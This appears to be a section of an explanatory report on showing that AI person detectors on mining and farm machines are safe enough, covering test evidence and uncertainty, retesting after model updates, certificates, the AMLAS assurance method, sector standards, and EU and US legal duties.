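A single failure rate can hide the conditions in which a detector is weak. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's working conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep separate evidence for each. They weight the results by how often each situation occurs. When they applied the method to a road-scene detector, they found that an overall rate hid weak spots and gaps in the data for people.

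The method records how much evidence is available as well as the success rate. With r successes and s failures, the uncertainty is

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A situation with no tests has an uncertainty of 1, and one with 98 tests has an uncertainty of 0.02. This measure depends only on the number of tests, so it can be far too low when the tests are correlated or the labels are poor. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers added more uncertainty to account for doubts about the dataset's quality.

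Dividing the evidence among situations also leaves less for each one. If the mine distinguished three levels of dust, three levels of light and four postures, it would have 36 situations. Showing a failure rate below 2% in each would take 5,364 failure-free encounters in total. The mine could get by with fewer if it accepted a higher rate in rare situations, as long as the overall rate, weighted by how often each situation occurs, stayed below 2%.

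Herd and colleagues suggest collecting evidence in shadow mode, in which the detector runs on a working machine but cannot control it. Each result still has to be checked against what was really there.

The records need to separate misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how an assessor's confidence recovers after one error. Enough correct results can restore it if the log records only that an error occurred, but the same assessor may never regain confidence if the log identifies the error as a miss.

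This happens when the assessor cannot rule out that a good detector makes false alarms but almost no misses. A single miss is then overwhelming evidence of a bad detector, but it can't be identified from the vague log. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, a finite number of correct results is enough in both cases.

### After a model update

Retraining, pruning or quantizing a detector produces a different model, so the old test results don't measure its failure rate. In TR 5469, ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement undermines the testing behind a safety claim. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that repairing conventional software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system.

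But discarding all the earlier evidence may be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds little.

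The paper's example assumes the car's software stays fixed and leaves updates to future work. A mine operator would also struggle to justify 90% confidence that a compressed detector is no worse than the original, since compression often weakens detection of rare cases first.

The mine can, however, reuse its recordings. If m_old and m_new are the old and new miss rates, and d is the share of encounters in which the old model detects the person but the new one doesn't, then

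m_new ≤ m_old + d

Suppose earlier tests support a miss rate of at most 1% for the old model. If the new model detects the person in all of 299 independent recorded encounters where the old model did, the mine can claim that d is at most about 1% and the new miss rate at most about 2%, with roughly 90% confidence in the combined claim. Software can find the disagreements, so people need to check only those frames.

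The recordings must come from the conditions in which the loader will work, and engineers must not have used them to train or tune the new model. If the mine revises the detector until it passes on the same 299 recordings, those recordings have become tuning data, and the mine needs new ones for the final test. Replaying video doesn't test the brakes or the delay on the loader's own computer, so the mine has to repeat some encounters using the real loader.

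## Certification routes and legal duties

A supplier can call a person detector "certified" even if nobody has measured how often it misses people. The mine with the loader therefore needs to know what the certificate covers and what the law requires for the mine's planned use of the detector.

### What a certificate covers

A component certificate covers one device, such as a camera with its computer and software. It gives the highest SIL the device can support and the conditions that apply. A certificate for a complete safety function would cover the camera, the controller and the brakes together, so the certifier would have to know the loader and its roads.

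Other certificates cover organizations. A process certificate confirms that a company follows set procedures when it develops safety products. A management-system certificate is broader. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages all its AI work. Neither kind measures any detector's miss rate.

The CE marking on a machine sold in Europe isn't a certificate. With it, the manufacturer declares that the machine meets EU requirements.

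### Three routes for the loader's detector

DGUV Test, which tests products for Germany's statutory accident insurers, sorts assistance systems into five classes. The table is based on DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026). Performance levels (PL) are the grades from a to e in the machinery standard ISO 13849. PL c falls within SIL 1, PL d corresponds to SIL 2, and PL e is the strictest.

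| Class | What the system does | PL or SIL |
|---|---|---|
| A | Informs the driver | Not required |
| B | Warns the driver | Not required |
| C | Intervenes, but the manufacturer does not rely on it to reduce risk | Not required |
| D | Intervenes, and the manufacturer relies on it to reduce risk | Full functional safety requirements |
| E | Runs the machine fully automatically, with no override | Outside these principles |

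As with usage levels, the same camera can be in class C or class D, depending on whether the safety claim relies on it.

If the detector is only an extra aid (classes A to C), its supplier has to show that the detector works in its intended surroundings and that it detects and signals its own failures. For class C, the design must also take functional safety into account. The mine, as the user, keeps full responsibility, so it has to show that its other safeguards are sufficient without the detector, even if drivers come to rely on the detector.

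The mine can instead base the safety claim on a conventional safeguard, such as a magnetic proximity system. It then needs evidence for that system's SIL and has to show that the AI can't override the system, delay it or greatly increase how often it has to act.

A safety claim that relies on the detector itself needs the most evidence, covering hardware reliability, a controlled development process, suitable training data and enough independent test encounters. The mine also needs a plan for retesting after every update and an assessor who accepts the overall argument.

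### Products with certificates

The most detailed public test for extra aids is DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026). The tester parks the machine and has a person stand or kneel in at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. In ten more positions, about a third of the person's body is hidden. The system must detect the person within 300 milliseconds and give a warning every time. It must also not mistake a waist-high cylinder in high-visibility colours for a person. This check would expose a detector that had learned to recognize the vest instead of the person.

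The procedure amounts to at least 86 trials with a fully visible person. If the trials were independent, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 3.4%. But in these trials the machine stands still, the light is at least 50 lux, there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, and nobody lies on the ground. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the system would reliably detect people from a moving loader in a dark, dusty tunnel.

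LUIS, a camera manufacturer, reports that its EDGE AI camera was certified under both sets of principles in March 2025, before the current editions took effect. The company calls the principles "the highest safety standards", although a warning camera can meet them without any safety integrity level (SIL).

Several conventional sensors could support the safety claim instead. SICK lists PL c and SIL 1 for its safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, with a protective field of up to 4 metres. That would just cover the 3.3 metres the loader in the earlier example needs to stop from 10 km/h on level ground, but not the 6.3 metres that braking alone takes on the 1-in-7 ramp. Sonair offers an ultrasonic sensor for uses up to SIL 2 and PL d, and markets it as a certified layer beneath any camera or AI system.

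Rain and fog can disturb a sensor outdoors. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* announces a certificate for SICK's outdoorScan3 under IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people. The certificate doesn't show that the scanner would work in mine dust.

TÜV SÜD certified a camera-based guard for press brakes, which are machines that bend metal, to SIL 3 and PL e, but only for temperatures from 0 to 50 °C and distances from 0.1 to 10 metres. Guarding the space around a press tool is also a much narrower task than finding people in a tunnel. The test report and user documentation are a mandatory part of the certificate, so a buyer needs both.

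At least one company reports a certificate for an AI detector that stops machines. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, for a camera sensor called NeuraSafe. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník reports that the certificate came from TÜV, a name used by several separate certifiers.

The announcement suggests that an assessor has accepted AI in a safety function at SIL 1, the only level where the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend against it. But Invanta doesn't give a detection rate or any limits on light, distance or posture. A mine operator would need the certificate and its test report to judge whether the result applies underground.

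### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. It is especially important for a learned detector because there is no complete specification to check it against.

In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such a case for a machine-learning model. It has six stages, applied here to the loader:

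1. Engineers define what the model must contribute. The automatic stop may fail in at most 2% of encounters. If the brakes and wiring account for 0.5%, the detector may miss at most 1.5% of people.
2. They turn this into requirements that someone can test, such as the partial specification given earlier for people within 15 metres.
3. They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, for instance by counting the pictures of people lying down in each tunnel.
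4. They record how they chose, trained and compressed the model.
5. They verify the finished model on data that its developers have not seen. A miss rate of at most 1.5% takes 199 independent encounters without a miss, for 95% confidence.
6. They test the model on the loader itself and plan how to notice when conditions no longer match those in the argument.

A gap early in the argument, such as requirements that leave out people lying down, can remain through all the later stages. AMLAS doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and completing it doesn't earn a SIL.

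Assurance cases can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A mine should therefore have independent reviewers look for encounters in which the detector would fail.

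The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS outlines similar work for its own industrial person detector, using a life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The institute is less optimistic than Invanta and concludes in its white paper that technical and legislative obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings.

### Standards for each sector

Each industry adapts functional safety to its own equipment. None of the six standards below appears to provide a complete method for approving a learned model.

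| Standard | Equipment | What it means for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Safety systems in process plants | Developers of new devices have to use IEC 61508 |
| ISO 13849 | Control systems of machines | Its software rules assume a written specification |
| IEC 62061 | Control systems of machines, graded by SIL | It excludes the design of complex programmable subsystems |
| ISO 17757 | Autonomous mining and earth-moving machines | It covers perception as part of the machine, without a method for showing that training data are sufficient |
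| ISO 25119 | Control systems of tractors and farm machines | Its software rules also start from a specification |
| ISO 18497 | Automated farm machines | It covers obstacle protection and how to validate it, but not how to train a model |

According to IEC (2026), IEC 62061 covers the design, integration and validation of a machine's safety controls. A mine could use it to combine a certified camera with the loader's controller and brakes, but the exclusion means the camera's developer would need another standard, usually IEC 61508.

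Two drafts may help fill gaps. The IEC draft (2026) covers safety sensors that protect people, including how well they detect under varied conditions. The draft from the German standards institute DIN (2025) contains tables of performance levels for earth-moving machinery.

### EU law after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. On 24 July 2026 the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act.

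The EU AI Act's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as AI safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity. This could include a model that detects leaks in a gas network. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the act covers directly, such as toys and lifts.

Systems already on the market are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a leak detector before the deadline can keep selling that model afterward under this exemption. The risk of losing the exemption could discourage the supplier from retraining the detector to correct a known weakness.

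The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties and left those requirements to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive.

The Machinery Regulation would cover the loader, but it excludes machinery on board mobile offshore units, so it would not cover a kick detector on a floating drilling rig. It also excludes tractors, but not machinery mounted on them. Tractors have their own EU law, which applies only to vehicles designed to reach at least 6 km/h. A weeding rover with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second (4.3 km/h) is too slow to be a tractor, so it counts as machinery.

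The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law that it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which they can extend by two more. To leave room for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. In early December 2026, there was no sign that it had done so.

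Until machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that its product meets the AI requirements. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body.

### What counts as a safety component

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component", which helps determine which AI systems are high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance does not count as having a safety function.

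A screen that highlights people for the loader's driver is hard to classify because it assists the driver, but its purpose is to prevent collisions. Claiming no SIL for it doesn't settle the question, because the definition depends on the screen's purpose and the effects of its failure. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), products that only assist users avoid automatic high-risk duties if their failure poses no health or safety risk.

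It is also unsettled whether a trained detector with fixed parameters is "self-evolving". Under the Machinery Regulation, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" need assessment by a third party, known in the EU as a notified body, as the European Parliament explains.

On a literal reading, a detector that stopped learning before it left the factory does not evolve. Intertek (2025) argues for a reading that considers the system's capabilities as well as when it learns, which could include fixed models. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading.

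The text on AI safety functions in the Commission's guide to the regulation is not ready. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four other chapters came out in October 2026, but the editorial group had not fully approved the AI drafts. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose a procedure in January without official guidance.

If the loader relies on its detector, the detector would probably need assessment by a notified body under either reading. The regulation separately lists protective devices that detect people. Their manufacturers can assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no such standard yet covers learned detectors.

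The interpretation matters more for other duties, such as record-keeping. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year, which would help accident investigators.

The mine can acquire legal duties too. Anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer. The regulation also covers "substantial modifications", meaning changes that the manufacturer did not plan for, that affect safety and that require new protective measures. Before fine-tuning a purchased detector, the mine should find out whether the supplier planned for this and who is responsible for the result.

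### The dispute over machinery

Supporters of the change wanted to avoid two sets of rules for one machine. EUROGIP explains that under the new arrangement, a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine again. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called for freeing industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket" and that the technology association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption. Parliament had wanted to move twelve product laws out of the act's direct scope, but the Council accepted only machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

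Trade unions object that nobody yet knows what the replacement rules will contain. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker, with no record to show why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that technical standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The consumer organization BEUC also warned of "dangerous loopholes".

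The Omnibus supports the unions on duplication, since it lists three articles of the AI Act that let companies combine their assessments. Their complaint about a two-year gap is weaker. High-risk duties for products that remain under the AI Act don't start until August 2028 either, so the general delay causes most of the gap. The move itself adds the risk that the delegated act will be late or weaker than the rules it replaces.

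Industry groups had also asked that the rules on self-evolving systems not apply until at least 24 months after the official guidance is complete. The union confederation ETUC replied that assessment by a notified body is crucial for such machines. The groups dropped the request in an updated paper in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

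### Mines and tractors in the United States

The 2015 US rule on proximity detection regulates what the equipment does at the mine, and covers most continuous mining machines in underground coal mines. The system must stop the machine before it touches a miner, and must prevent the machine from moving if the system's parts on the machine aren't working properly. Someone must check those parts at the start of each shift.

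The rule sets no SIL and no permitted miss rate. It also requires a warning on a device the miner wears, so a camera alone could not comply, however well it detected people. The rule does not cover load-haul-dump units. A US coal mine could voluntarily add a camera to one, but the camera could not replace the system required on the mine's continuous mining machines.

California has long regulated the driver of farm equipment rather than its detection system. The state's workplace safety rules require an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment moving under its own power, with a narrow exception for slow machines guided by furrows. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a request from the tractor manufacturer Monarch to change this requirement.

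Under that rule, a farmer can't leave a driverless tractor to till a field alone, even if tests show that it almost never misses a person. An operator on board can brake for someone the cameras miss, but may stop watching after months without an incident. Riding on board also exposes the operator to rollovers and pesticides.
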